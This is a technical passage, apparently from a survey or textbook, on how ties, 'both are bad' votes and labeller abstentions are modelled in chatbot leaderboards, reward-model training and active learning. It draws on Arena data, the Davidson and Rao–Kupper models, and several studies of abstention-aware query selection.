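All the tie models described so far assume that ties become more common as two scores get closer. Chatbot leaderboards collect enough votes to test this. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, about a third of the votes are ties or "both are bad".

### Do closely rated models draw more often?

Tang and colleagues suspected that draws depend more on the question than on the models. They analysed 106,000 battles among 55 text models, 24,000 among 13 search agents and 30,000 among 17 models that read images. They grouped the text battles by the difference between the two models' ratings and divided the chance of a draw in each group by the chance in the rest of the battles. This risk ratio stayed close to 1 for nine tenths of the battles and fell only to between 0.89 and 0.96 in the tenth with the largest rating differences.

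Davidson's model predicts a very similar result, so the result is less damaging to the tie models than it looks. The ratings correctly predicted the winner of about 61.5% of the decisive text battles, which corresponds to a typical gap of 0.47 in log-odds. If equal models tie a third of the time (ν = 1), models at that gap tie 32.7% of the time. When the stronger model wins three times as often as the weaker, the tie rate is still 30.2%, a risk ratio of 0.92 relative to the typical gap. An exact comparison is impossible because Tang and colleagues report percentiles of the rating difference rather than its size. A stricter test would need pairs in which one model wins ten times as often as the other, where Davidson's model predicts 22% ties.

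They also tested whether draws help predict later results. Four rating systems went through the battles in order, predicting each outcome as a win, loss or draw before updating the ratings. In a second run, the systems skipped the update after every draw but still had to predict draws.

| Rating system | Average relative gain in accuracy from skipping draw updates |
|---|---|
| Elo | 3.0% |
| Bradley–Terry, updated online | 1.1% |
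| Glicko-2 | 0.7% |
| TrueSkill | 0.5% |

These are relative gains on accuracies of roughly 43–47% in the search and image datasets, so a 3% gain is little more than one percentage point. Skipping the same number of randomly chosen updates did not help. Tang and colleagues conclude that draws largely do not indicate equal ability.

Part of the gain may come from how the systems handle draws. Elo and Glicko-2 count a draw as half a win, which compresses the gaps between ratings. The Bradley–Terry version records a draw as both a win and a loss, which moves the ratings twice as far as a half-win would. Elo's constant K sets the size of each update and how much ratings fluctuate by chance. If ties follow Davidson's model exactly, with ν = 1, counting draws as half-wins shrinks small gaps by a third but chance fluctuations by only 18%. Skipping draws instead makes the gaps 22% larger relative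 to the fluctuations, even though ties in this example depend on how closely matched the two sides are.

Reducing K by a third would have the same effect. The control with random omissions cannot rule this out, because it makes the ratings change more slowly without changing the gaps they settle at or how much they fluctuate around those gaps. A fairer test would tune K separately with and without draws.

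TrueSkill has its own draw margin and makes smaller updates as evidence accumulates, so neither objection applies strongly to it. It also gained the least. In the image dataset, its overall accuracy rose from 47.17% to 47.45%, but its accuracy at picking the winner of decisive battles fell from 69.95% to 69.74%. In the text dataset, its accuracy on decisive battles rose from 61.52% to 62.01%, a statistically significant gain. A small part of the effect therefore seems to remain.

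### Equal answers from unequal models

There is more direct evidence that draws are related to the query. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate the queries in 3,000 text battles for difficulty and subjectivity, each from 0 to 5. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on queries rated 0 for difficulty, and 1.35 times as likely on those rated 0 for subjectivity. Most other ratings made no significant difference, though the most subjective queries had fewer draws. If 35% of all battles are draws, a ratio of 1.37 means that about 48% of battles on the easiest queries are draws, so voters still pick a winner in roughly half of them.

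Two models asked for the capital of Australia will probably both reply "Canberra". A tie is then the correct verdict on the answers, even if one model is far better at mathematics. The finding is a reason to doubt that tied models are equally good, but it does not show that their answers were unequal. A reward model scores answers to a particular prompt, so a tie of this kind is good evidence that the two scores should be equal, and a loss that pulls them together is appropriate.

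For a leaderboard, the right treatment depends on what the ranking should measure. Suppose half of all prompts are so easy that every vote is a tie, and on the other half model A beats model B 75% of the time. Dropping ties gives a log-odds gap of 1.10, which measures the difference on prompts that separate the models. Counting each tie as half a win for each model gives 0.51, which measures the difference on the average prompt a user sends.

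Tang and colleagues treat every vote without a winner as a draw, which pools ties with "both are bad" votes. In Arena votes from 2023 and 2024, Chen and colleagues counted 18.7% ties and 17.0% "both are bad". Easy questions should produce more ties, and hard questions more "both are bad" votes. These two trends could cancel in a pooled count, which may be why Tang and colleagues found no excess of draws on hard queries.

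### Letting the tie rate vary

The plain Rao–Kupper and Davidson models use one tie parameter for every pair and every prompt. Fitted to Arena's votes, a Rao–Kupper model of this type had prediction errors of 10–20%. A more flexible version gives each pair its own log-threshold, η_ij. Estimating all of these separately would take 8,256 parameters for 129 models, so the method builds them from a few parameters per model. In the simplest case,

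η_ij = g_i + g_j,

where g_i describes how prone model i is to ties. That takes 129 parameters. The scores still determine which model is stronger, while the new parameters allow two pairs with the same score gap to tie at different rates. This fits the votes considerably better than a single threshold.

The same two models may tie on a factual question but not on a poem, and a pair-specific threshold cannot capture that difference. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model to read a prompt and predict every chatbot's Bradley–Terry score on it. In the version that handles ties, the tie parameter also depends on the prompt.

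Ignoring differences in threshold between prompts can make ties look unrelated to closeness, just as mixing cautious and decisive labellers can. A single threshold chosen to match the tie rate between equally good models predicts too few ties between unequal ones, even if ties on each prompt follow the threshold model exactly.

### How leaderboards count ties and "both are bad"

According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site still ranks models with the Bradley–Terry model and counts only votes that people cast before they learn the models' names. *Arena-Rank*, published under the company's earlier name, LMArena, introduces the public package behind all the site's leaderboards. Its example fits a Bradley–Terry model without a tie parameter to 140,000 votes, and it has no visible step that removes ties. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* shows that the dataset records ties and "both bad"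 votes separately.

The company does not explain in these places how the package converts the two kinds of vote without a winner. Most likely both still count as half a win for each model, which would be consistent with the older practice of recording a draw as a win and a loss. Years ago, in *Human level representation?*, a discussion on the leaderboard's Hugging Face page, users complained that the buttons for these two votes had the same effect.

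Arena calls two models "tied" on its leaderboard if their rank spreads overlap. A rank spread is the range of ranks a model could have, given all the models' confidence intervals, so two models can be tied in this sense without any tie votes between them.

A tie also affects the next vote in the same conversation. When a visitor continues after choosing a winner, both newly drawn models receive the winning answer as context. After a tie or a "both bad" vote, each new model receives the previous answer from its own side of the screen, so the next comparison is partly between those earlier answers. About 30% of the votes in the release followed an earlier vote in the same session, though not always a tie.

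If "both are bad" counts as a half-win for each model, the scores can change when voters' standards change. Chen and colleagues examined fourteen pairs of unchanged models that Arena's visitors judged often in both 2023 and 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, while the share of decisive votes fell and the share of ties stayed level. Suppose the stronger model wins 65% of the decisive votes in both years, and 18.7% of all votes are ties. If ties and "both are bad" votes count as half-wins, the fitted gap between the models falls from 0.40 to 0.35, a drop of about 8 points on the usual Elo scale, although neither model has changed. Dropping both kinds of vote gives a gap of 0.62 in both years.

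Other analysts read the same vote differently. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* records a win as 1, a tie as 0.5, and both a loss and "both bad" as 0. These codes make sense as a measure of whether a model satisfied the user, but a Bradley–Terry model fitted to them would count every "both bad" vote as a win for the second model in the pair. On Scale AI's rival leaderboard, users who prefer neither answer must choose between "both good" and "both bad", according to the *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*.

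A better option is to give the vote its own outcome, as Frick and colleagues do in what they call a grounded Rao–Kupper model. One can see the idea by adding an imaginary third answer that stands for the voter's standard. If its strength is s and all three perceptions have Gumbel noise, both real answers fall short of it with probability

P(both bad) = s/(s + λ_i + λ_j).

With s = 1, two answers of strength 1 are both rejected a third of the time, while two answers of strength 4 are both rejected a ninth of the time. Adding the same constant to both scores now changes the probabilities, so the scores measure absolute quality as well as rank. A Hugging Face user had proposed much the same thing, with both models losing to a "hypothetical perfect AI".

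The formula also shows roughly how quickly standards rose. Chen and colleagues estimate that an average model from August 2024 would score about 78% against one from May 2023, a gap of roughly 1.3. Yet the site-wide share of "both are bad" votes was 19.4% in the first of those months and 20.6% in the second, so under the formula log s must also have risen by about 1.3. A developer who trains on such votes therefore needs a standard that can change with time. Chen and colleagues show that this change can be estimated from comparisons between other models. When they estimated monthly shifts from pairs that did not include a given model and subtracted them, that model's average upward trend in "both are bad" votes fell from 1.40 to 0.19 percentage points a month.

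### When the tie is an average of opposite preferences

The earlier example of the gold and silver necklaces came from a dataset in which annotators often disagreed. Some may have wanted a detailed answer and others a short one. If their votes split evenly between the two answers, the result looks like a tie once a developer averages the labels, even if no annotator thought the answers were equal. In HelpSteer3-Preference, an average of zero can arise only from such a split.

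A tie button can distinguish disagreement among labellers from indifference. Let θ = 3, and suppose half the labellers prefer the first answer by a gap of 2 and the other half prefer the second by the same gap. The next table compares this group with one in which everyone finds the answers equally good.

| Labellers | First wins, per 1,000 | Ties | Second wins | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
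| All indifferent | 250 | 500 | 250 | 50:50 |
| Half prefer each answer | 377 | 246 | 377 | 50:50 |

A developer cannot tell the two groups apart from forced choices, but one group's tie rate is twice the other's. This kind of disagreement may be one reason the Viennese students' tie rates for Milan were uneven. If the developer already knows θ, about 16 labels for a single pair are enough to separate tie rates of 50% and 25% by two standard errors. Three to five annotators per pair, as in HelpSteer3-Preference, are too few, so in practice the developer would have to pool many similar pairs.

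If one score must serve everyone, a gap of zero is a reasonable compromise between the two halves, and training on the individual votes with the usual loss produces it. Averaging the votes and training on the result as a tie would also produce zero, but would discard the information that the two halves disagreed. Fitting a tie model to the averages would be worse, because θ would then measure disagreement between people rather than the limits of anyone's perception.

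A developer who keeps each annotator's vote has better options, such as letting scores depend on the user or training the reward model to predict the spread of opinion as well as the average. Either would allow a chatbot to ask how long an answer the user wants, whereas a score gap of zero gives it no reason to ask.

### When labellers do not look closely

A labeller may also miss a difference that is large and important. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models this by multiplying the true gap by an attention factor b:

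log-odds of choosing the first answer = h + b·d,

where h is a habit such as favouring the first position. If h is zero, an even division of votes can mean that d is near zero or that b is. Collecting more votes does not help, because they reveal only the product b·d.

Xing's model has no tie outcome, but a tie threshold is easy to add. With θ = 3 and a true gap of 3, attentive labellers tie 11% of the time. If their attention falls to a third, they behave as if the gap were 1 and tie 41.5% of the time. A model trained on their labels with a Rao–Kupper loss would then learn a gap of 1, so a serious mistake that is hard to spot would count as a minor one.

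Uneven attention can even reverse a ranking. In Xing's example, the true scores of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. Labellers prefer A to B and A to C 60% of the time, but prefer B to C 88% of the time because C's fault is easy to notice next to B. The better item wins most of the comparisons in every pair, but the Bradley–Terry model ranks B first because B has the most wins overall.

If one set of scores explains all the votes, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must add up to zero. Xing tested this on 15,001 decisive Arena votes covering 32 models, after dropping ties. The part of the log-odds that no scores could explain was 4.2% of the total, compared with 2.5% expected from chance (p = 0.008). When ties were counted as half-wins, the evidence weakened to p = 0.06. Xing suggests that many uninformative labels diluted the signal. But counting ties as half-wins shrinks the log-odds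 more than it shrinks their noise, so it would weaken this test whatever the ties meant. Xing acknowledges that the inconsistency could also come from mixing different prompts and voters.

Response times may help to distinguish a close pair from one the judge neglected. Xing reanalysed 31,854 judgements in which 25 people chose which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close to the target, and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice carried 0.0001 bits of information about the size of the difference, while a response time carried 0.035. That is still very little, and response times for long answers would also include reading time, which is unrelated to how close the answers are.

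The slope relating the true difference to the log-odds of a correct choice also varied between participants, from 0.45 to 2.70. In *am-ELO*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) estimate such a slope for each Arena annotator together with the models' scores. Annotators with low slopes have less influence, and a negative slope identifies someone who tends to vote against the consensus.

The method codes a tie as 0.5, which penalises cautious annotators as well as careless ones. Suppose one annotator never declares ties and another follows Davidson's model with ν = 2, and both have the same odds of preferring the better answer when they pick a winner. The second annotator's labels average σ(d/2) instead of σ(d), so the method rates that person as half as discerning as the first. A likelihood with a separate tie outcome and a tie threshold for each annotator would avoid this. It would still need some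 pairs with a known large difference, because only those pairs show whether an annotator who reports a tie has read the answers.

### When the answers are hard to compare

A labeller may decline to choose between two answers without believing that they are equally good. For example, someone who has just received a medical diagnosis might ask a chatbot about it. If one answer is warm and reassuring and the other is thorough and precise, the labeller may think each is better in its own way. Economists call such preferences incomplete.

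Experimenters can distinguish indifference from an inability to compare two options by slightly improving one of them, for example by adding a few cents to it. Someone who was indifferent should now choose the improved option, while someone who could not compare the two may still be unable to. Experimenters can also charge a small fee for postponing the decision, which an indifferent person has no reason to pay.

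The first test needs care because a perceptual threshold also hides small improvements. For chatbot answers, the solution is to also compare the improved answer with its original. Let A be the reassuring answer, B the thorough one, and A+ a version of A with a factual error corrected. Suppose labellers prefer A+ to A 71% of the time, which at θ = 3 means a score gap of 2. If A and B have the same score, A+ should also beat B 71% of the time. If most labellers still decline to choose between A+ and B, a single scale with one threshold cannot explain it. Extra noise in comparing unlike answers cannot explain it either, because that would add wins for B rather than ties.

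Bakshi and colleagues found that Arena votes between versions of one model were unusually decisive. This finding loosely fits this pattern, but it does not establish that voters find dissimilar answers incomparable.

Treating incomparable pairs as ties distorts the scores of answers that labellers can compare. Suppose a developer has the same number of labels for each pair among A+, A and B. Forced choices between A+ and A reflect their true gap of 2, while every label for the pairs involving B is a tie, counted as half a win for each answer. The ties pull A+'s score down and A's score up towards B's, shrinking the Bradley–Terry gap between A+ and A to 1.09. Leaving out the incomparable pairs, as one would abstentions, restores the gap of 2. To use those pairs as well, the developer would have to ask about warmth and accuracy separately and fit a score for each.

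## What can a learner gain from a labeller who abstains?

In active learning, an algorithm called the learner chooses each new example based on earlier results and sends it to a labeller, called the oracle, which is usually a person. If the labeller declines, the learner has used a query without getting a label. The refusal may still be useful if the labeller declines more often on some examples than on others. Researchers in this field call every such refusal an abstention, whatever the reason, so they would count a tie as one.

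### Searching for a cut-off

Suppose a developer wants to find the length at which labellers start to call an answer too long, and the true cut-off is 300 words. If labellers always give the correct label, binary search works well. The learner queries a 500-word answer, which is labelled too long, then a 250-word answer, and so on. Each label halves the range, so ten labels narrow a range of 1,000 words to about one. With answers of random length, the same precision would take about 2,000 labels.

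Real labellers make mistakes near the cut-off or decline to answer. Suppose the response rate, the share of queries that return a label, equals the square root of the distance from the cut-off in thousands of words. Labellers then respond to 22% of queries at 250 words, 45% at 500 and 67% at 750. If the response rate depends only on distance, the rise between 500 and 750 means that the cut-off is closer to 500, so the learner can rule out every length above 750 words as the cut-off. About 37 queries at each of these two lengths are enough to separate their response rates by two standard errors. This step does not use the labels, so it would work even if they were random.

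Now suppose labellers decline 68% of the time at every length between 200 and 400 words. Once the search reaches this range, the learner can't use abstentions to locate the cut-off. It must rely on the labels, each of which takes about three queries to get.

### How many queries can abstentions save?

*Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers* (Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi, 2016) turns this kind of search into an algorithm. The algorithm repeatedly queries the three points that divide the current range into quarters and runs two kinds of test on the results. One compares the response rates at the outer points with the rate in the middle. The other checks whether the labels at an outer point lean clearly to one side. As soon as either test finds a significant difference, the algorithm discards a quarter of the range and continues with the rest.

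The algorithm's final estimate is reliable under weak conditions. The response rate must never fall as the distance from the cut-off grows, and labels must not be wrong more than half the time. The number of queries depends on how the labeller behaves close to the cut-off. Let f(Δ) be the response rate at distance Δ, and let labels be wrong with probability at most ½(1 − CΔ^β), so that a larger β allows worse labels near the cut-off. To find the cut-off to within ε, the algorithm needs roughly

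1/(f(ε) ε^(2β)) queries if it relies on labels, and

1/f(ε) queries if it can rely on abstentions.

The first formula holds because labels at distance ε lean towards the truth by only about ε^β. Detecting such a lean takes about 1/ε^(2β) labels, and each label takes 1/f(ε) queries. The second holds because the two response rates being compared are both close to f(ε) and differ by a fixed fraction of it. Since responses are rare, the variance per query is also about f(ε), so 1/f(ε) queries are enough to tell the rates apart. If f(Δ) = Δ and β = 1, a precision of 0.01 takes about a million queries with labels and a hundred with abstentions, ignoring constants and logarithms.

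The saving requires the response rate to keep falling by at least a fixed proportion as the distance shrinks, all the way to zero at the cut-off, so a labeller with a flat response rate does not qualify. The developer need not know in advance which case applies, because the algorithm acts on whichever test succeeds first. An earlier method, from 2015, needed to be given the exponents that describe the labeller. Yan and colleagues also prove lower bounds showing that, in each case, there are labellers with whom no algorithm can do better, apart from logarithmic factors. For abstentions, the proof covers response rates that grow as a power of the distance, up to its square.

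They conclude that a labeller who abstains is easier to learn from than one who guesses. For example, at distance 0.01, one labeller might always give a label but be right only 50.5% of the time, while another gives a label 1% of the time but is always right. The learner needs about 40,000 labels from the first to determine the correct side by two standard errors, but only 100 queries on average to get a decisive label from the second.

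These results depend on two assumptions. The first is that the learner can query the same point repeatedly and get an independent response each time, which is reasonable with a crowd of labellers but not with one person who remembers the question. The second is that the problem has few features. With several, the algorithm searches along many parallel lines and joins the cut-offs it finds into a surface. With five features and a fairly smooth boundary, reaching a precision of 0.01 takes about 10,000 times as many queries as with one feature.

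### Can a missing label be worth more than the label?

Abstentions can also help when the learner has no say in which examples the labeller sees. Ahfock and McLachlan (2019), in *An Apparent Paradox*, show a set of cell measurements in which experts had left some cells unclassified, mostly near the boundaries between classes. They modelled two normally distributed classes whose labels are more likely to be missing near the boundary. The information about the boundary is then

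I(all labels) − I(the missing labels) + I(the pattern of missing labels).

If labels are missing at random, the last term is zero and the missing labels only lose information. If the missing labels cluster at the boundary, the last term can be larger than the loss. In one example, the class means are two standard deviations apart and 39% of labels are missing, including 95% of those at the boundary. The incomplete sample is then as informative as a fully labelled one 6.4 times its size. When missingness is only weakly linked to the boundary and 87% of labels are missing, the sample is only as informative as a fully labelled one half its size.

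The result seems less paradoxical given that each abstention comes from a labeller who already knows roughly where the boundary is. A full set of labels with the hard cases marked would be better still. The lowest grade on Llama 2's annotation scale came close to this, since annotators had to choose but could mark the choice "unsure".

Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan (2026) find smaller gains in a three-class problem in *Informative Label Missingness in Multiclass Classification*. A sample with 30% of its labels missing is worth 0.76 of a fully labelled one if the labels are missing at random, and 1.14 if their absence is strongly tied to uncertainty about the class. They measure uncertainty from 0, where the class is certain, to 1, where all classes are equally likely. For the incomplete sample to be worth more than the fully labelled one, the log-odds of a missing label must rise by more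 than 2.9 over this range if 10% of labels are missing, and by more than 6.6 if 60% are.

A weak link can be worse than none because it shifts the missing labels towards the boundary, where labels are most valuable. This loss grows in proportion to the strength of the link, whereas the information in the pattern of missing labels grows only with the square of that strength, so it is negligible when the link is weak. Related work finds similar limits. In *Informative missingness and its implications in semi-supervised learning* (2025), the gain is largest when classes overlap moderately and the link is strong. *Learning from Uncertainty-dependent Missing Labels for Semi-supervised Classification* (2026) reports about three times as much information about the boundary as when the same number of labels are missing at random, but the advantage disappears when too many are missing.

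### Learning when the labeller will respond

A learner that pays for every query can also use abstentions more simply, to predict which examples will get labels. *Bayesian Active Learning with Abstention Feedbacks* (Nguyen, Ho and colleagues, 2019) gives the learner two probability distributions, one over the correct labels and one over the labeller's abstention rate on each example. A label updates both. Because the two start out independent, an abstention updates only the second and never changes the learner's estimate of the boundary.

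The method chooses the example with the highest value of

1 − a² − (1 − a)² Σ_y p_y²,

where a is the estimated chance of an abstention and p_y the estimated probability of label y. For an example with two equally likely labels, the value is 0.5 if the labeller is certain to respond and 0.67 if the chance of abstention is one third. It drops below 0.5 only when that chance exceeds two thirds. The rule therefore prefers a moderate risk of refusal to none, because it gives credit for learning the labeller's habits as well as the labels. This makes sense if the developer will employ the same labeller again, but less so otherwise.

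Nguyen and colleagues prove that this rule achieves more than 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the best possible average value of their objective for any number of queries. The objective is the share of prior probability that the labels and abstentions together rule out. A second rule has the same guarantee for the worst case. The average-case guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because even a poor learner soon passes 63%. If the labeller never abstains, two queries with independent, evenly balanced labels already rule out 75%. The theorem also gives no direct guarantee of accuracy.

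In their experiments, the learner made 300 queries to sort newsgroup posts into two topics, and the simulated labeller always gave the same response to the same post. When the labeller declined posts on unrelated topics, the new rules beat both random choice and ordinary active learning once abstentions exceeded 40%. When it declined the easiest posts, they beat both above 50%. When it declined the hardest posts, which is the case most like a tie, they beat both only between 20% and 40%. In this last case, they did best at every abstention level if given a good estimate of the abstention rates from the start, so the difficulty was largely in having to learn those rates. The independence assumption is also false in this case, because refusals on hard posts show where the boundary between the topics lies, and the method cannot use this information.

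### Two kinds of information in one query

Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan (2026), in *Risk-optimal active learning with informative abstention*, combine the two ideas. Their learner chooses its queries, and lets abstentions change its estimate of the boundary. For a classifier with a single unknown parameter, the expected information from one query is

I = pJ + p(1 − p)s².

Here p is the probability of getting a label, J is the information a label would carry, and the sensitivity s is the change in the log-odds of a response when the classifier's parameter increases by one unit. The first term is the expected information from a label, allowing for the chance of not getting one. The second is the information from seeing whether the labeller responds. It is zero if the labeller is certain to respond or certain to abstain, or if the response rate does not depend on the classifier's parameter.

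The second term overstates the gain, because the learner also has to estimate how reticent the labeller is. If the learner has queried examples on only one side of the boundary and gets fewer labels than expected, the boundary may be closer than the learner thought, or the labeller may be more cautious. To correct for this, the method replaces s with the residual from a weighted regression of s on the sensitivities to the labeller's own parameters. The residual is zero if a change in the labeller's habits could produce all the same effects as moving the boundary. Queries on both sides help, because moving the boundary makes responses rarer on one side and more common on the other, which a general change in caution does not.

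The choice of queries also affects what the learner can estimate. Suppose the log-odds of a response are a constant plus a slope times the example's uncertainty. If the learner queries only at the boundary, every example has the same uncertainty, so the learner cannot separate the constant from the slope.

The unadjusted second term is zero at the boundary. Uncertainty peaks there, so moving the boundary slightly barely changes the example's uncertainty, and therefore its response rate. In the strongest setting of the simulations, a query at the boundary carries 0.039 units of information about the classifier's intercept, all from the label. The new rule's value is highest well to one side of the boundary, where the label contributes 0.053 units and the response contributes 0.293 before the adjustment.

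The last step weights the information by its effect on classification errors, since an improvement that does not move the boundary does not reduce errors. The table shows how many avoidable errors the resulting classifiers made per 100,000 cases after 900 queries. Entropy sampling queries the most uncertain examples. The discounted rule counts only the information from the label, discounted for the chance that the labeller abstains. The fourth rule uses the full information calculation but omits the value of the response from the ranking.

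| Link between uncertainty and abstention | Random | Entropy | Discounted | Full calculation, response not ranked | Response-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 52 | 51 | 52 | 55 |
| Moderate | 52 | 61 | 46 | 47 | 36 |
| Strong | 33 | 63 | 18 | 18 | 17 |

The random column shows the value of informative abstention most clearly. The labeller responded to 40% of random queries in every setting, yet the excess errors fell by two thirds as the link grew stronger. Every rule fitted its classifier to the abstentions as well as the labels, so a learner could get this benefit even by choosing queries at random. Entropy sampling did worse than random choice once there was a link. It kept selecting queries near the boundary, where the labeller responded to only about 20% of them in the strong setting.

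Ranking queries by the value of the response added little more. With a moderate link, it removed 23% of the excess errors, or about one error per 10,000 cases. In the other five comparisons with informative abstention, its effect could not be distinguished from zero. The simulated labeller followed exactly the formula that the learner fitted, and Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan leave open what happens when the formula is wrong. Their proof that the method approaches the best design covers a pilot followed by one fixed plan on new examples. The experiments instead revised the plan after every batch.

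### A replay of human abstentions

They also tested the rules on 2,999 consumer complaints, which ten annotators had each tried to sort into six product categories. The annotators could decline to answer, and their individual response rates ranged from about 75% to 97%. The overall rate was 97% for the 10% of complaints that were easiest for a classifier and 83% for the hardest 10%. In the replay, a query returned a label only if the annotator had given one, but the label was always the official category, so the test kept the annotators' abstentions and removed their mistakes.

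Each learner began with 300 random queries and then chose more. The table gives the error rate on held-out complaints, averaged over the annotators and 30 repetitions.

| Further queries | Random | Entropy | Discounted | Response-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 26.0% | 24.6% | 25.8% | 25.8% |
| 300 | 25.4% | 24.1% | 24.4% | 24.3% |
| 450 | 25.0% | 23.8% | 23.7% | 23.5% |
| 600 | 24.7% | 23.5% | 23.2% | 23.1% |

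The response-aware rule had the lowest error at the two largest query budgets, and entropy sampling had the lowest at the two smaller ones. Entropy sampling led by 1.2 points after 150 queries, a larger margin than the response-aware rule had over it at either of the larger budgets. The response-aware rule's advantage at 600 queries was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Its advantage over the discounted rule was significant at both larger budgets but amounted to 0.12 percentage points, or about one complaint in a test set of 900. Only one of the ten annotators showed a significant difference when considered separately. A rule that ignored abstention when choosing queries matched the discounted rule to the first decimal place at every budget. There may be little to gain from predicting refusals when annotators label 83% of even the hardest cases.

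### Ties as abstentions near a gap of zero

A paired comparison is also a case to classify, as either "the first answer is better" or "the second is better", with the boundary at a score gap of d = 0. If ties come from a threshold, labellers abstain most often at this boundary, and the abstention rate depends on the same scores that the learner estimates.

The large savings that Yan and colleagues found do not carry over, however, because they depend on a labeller who almost never responds close to the boundary. Under the Rao–Kupper model with θ = 3, labellers still choose an answer half the time at d = 0, and the tie rate is almost flat around that point, falling from 50.0% at a gap of 0 to 49.9% at 0.1 and 47.7% at 0.5. A learner that knew θ exactly would need about 1.1 million comparisons to tell a gap of 0.1 from zero by the tie rate alone, but about 1,400 from the wins and losses.

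Ties give the learner more information about pairs that are further apart, so dropping ties loses the largest share of the information for those pairs. The classification example showed the same pattern, where the value of a response was zero at the boundary and high to either side. Estimating Davidson's ν from the same pair as the gap also loses information, as having to estimate the labeller's habits did.

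Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan assume that, for a given example, abstention does not depend on which label the labeller would have given. This holds in Davidson's model but not in the Rao–Kupper model, where a learner that applied their formulas unchanged would exaggerate the gaps, as dropping ties does. A likelihood with three outcomes avoids this error.

Skips need a separate model, because their rate may depend on the topic rather than on d. In the replay, the model of the annotators' responses included the complaint's length as well as its difficulty. A developer could add the prompt's topic in the same way, or give labellers separate buttons.

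### When the learner itself may abstain

In other work, the labeller always responds, but the trained classifier may abstain. *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (Zhu and Nowak, 2022) gives the classifier a penalty of 1 for a wrong prediction and ½ − γ for an abstention. With γ = 0.01, the penalty for abstaining is 0.49, just below the expected penalty of 0.5 for a random guess.

Even this small concession saves many labels. Suppose that 50.1% of labellers would prefer the first of two answers. Identifying the majority preference with a margin of two standard errors takes about a million labels. Establishing that the share is between 49% and 51% takes about 10,000, and the classifier can then abstain on the pair. Zhu and Nowak's algorithm keeps a range of plausible values for this share and requests a label only if the range includes 50% and extends outside 49% to 51%. A range of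 47% to 53% leads to a query, 49.5% to 50.6% to an abstention, and 52% to 60% to a prediction. The number of labels grows only as a power of log(1/ε), where ε is the permitted excess error. Without the option to abstain, it generally grows as a power of 1/ε.

Zhu and Nowak also describe a problem with learners that query whatever they are uncertain about. If an example's labels are truly split 50:50, more labels won't show which class is more likely, and either prediction is equally good. Such a learner can waste its labelling budget there while neglecting examples where mistakes matter more. In preference data, pairs of equally good answers have this property. A developer who only wants to pick the better answer should stop querying these pairs early, but they provide the most information per label to a developer who needs to know the size of the gaps between answers.

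## Which pairs should be shown when people may answer "about equal" or skip?

An algorithm that chooses which pairs people compare can ask about options that nobody can tell apart. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) describes a household robot that has to learn how fast its owner wants it to reach for a plate. If every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely at the start, the robot could ask whether the owner prefers 4.9 or 5.1. A correct answer would rule out half of the possible speeds, but the owner can't see the difference between the two.

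### Why volume removal selects identical options

In this kind of learning, the reward for a movement is a weighted sum of features, such as its speed and its distance from obstacles. The learner doesn't know the weights, so it keeps many candidate sets of weights and a probability for each. After every reply, it multiplies each candidate's probability by the probability of that reply under the candidate's weights.

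Volume removal, a popular selection method in robotics, picks the pair for which it expects this step to remove the most total probability, before rescaling. Let P̄(q) be the probability of reply q, averaged over the candidates. The expected loss is

Σ_q P̄(q)[1 − P̄(q)] = 1 − Σ_q P̄(q)².

With two possible replies, this is at most ½, and it reaches ½ when both replies are equally likely on average.

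Bıyık and colleagues prove that a pair of identical options always maximizes volume removal. Each reply then has probability ½ under every candidate, so either reply halves every candidate's probability, and rescaling restores the probabilities the learner had before. They argue that volume removal works in practice only because the search for the best pair tends to stop at a local optimum, which is often more informative than the global one.

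They also note that an "about equal" reply stops identical options from being the best possible pair, but this depends on the threshold for giving that reply. With three replies the maximum is ⅔, reached only when all three are equally likely on average. In the Rao–Kupper model with θ = 2, identical options tie a third of the time, which makes the three replies equally likely, so the pair reaches the maximum again.

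### Questions the learner cannot predict but people can answer

Bıyık and colleagues propose choosing the pair with the largest information gain. Entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, measures uncertainty in bits. It is 0 for a certain outcome and 1 for a fair coin toss. The expected fall in entropy about the weights ω after a reply q is H(ω) − E_q[H(ω|q)]. Both this expression and the one below equal H(ω) + H(q) − H(ω, q), so the information gain is also

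I = H(q) − E_ω[H(q|ω)].

Here H(q) is the learner's uncertainty about the reply, and H(q|ω) is the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the person's weights ω. The rule therefore favours questions whose answers the learner can't predict but the person can give with confidence.

Volume removal gives the same score, ½, to the following two questions, although their information gains differ. In question A the options are identical, so the learner's uncertainty about the answer is 1 bit, the person's is also 1 bit, and the gain is zero. In question B, half of the candidates imply a 95% chance that the person picks the first option, and the other half imply a 95% chance that the person picks the second. The learner's uncertainty is again 1 bit, but the person's is only 0.29 bits, so the gain is 0.71 bits.

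The next table extends the example to ties. The learner assigns equal probability to the gap d being g or −g. Replies follow the Rao–Kupper model with log θ = 1, the value Bıyık and colleagues used in their experiments. At this value, identical options tie 46% of the time.

| g | Volume removed, forced choice | Volume removed, ties allowed | Bits gained, forced choice | Bits gained, ties allowed |
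|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.77 |

When ties are allowed, volume removal even ranks a pair of identical options above the clearest pair, because people seldom answer "about equal" to a clear pair, so their replies are less evenly spread. Information gain ranks the pairs sensibly whether or not ties are allowed.

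The tie option adds little when the goal is to find out which item is better, since a tie is equally likely whether the gap is g or −g. It helps more when the better item is known but the size of the gap is not. If the gap is either 1 or 3, a forced choice yields 0.07 bits of information and a three-way reply yields 0.13.

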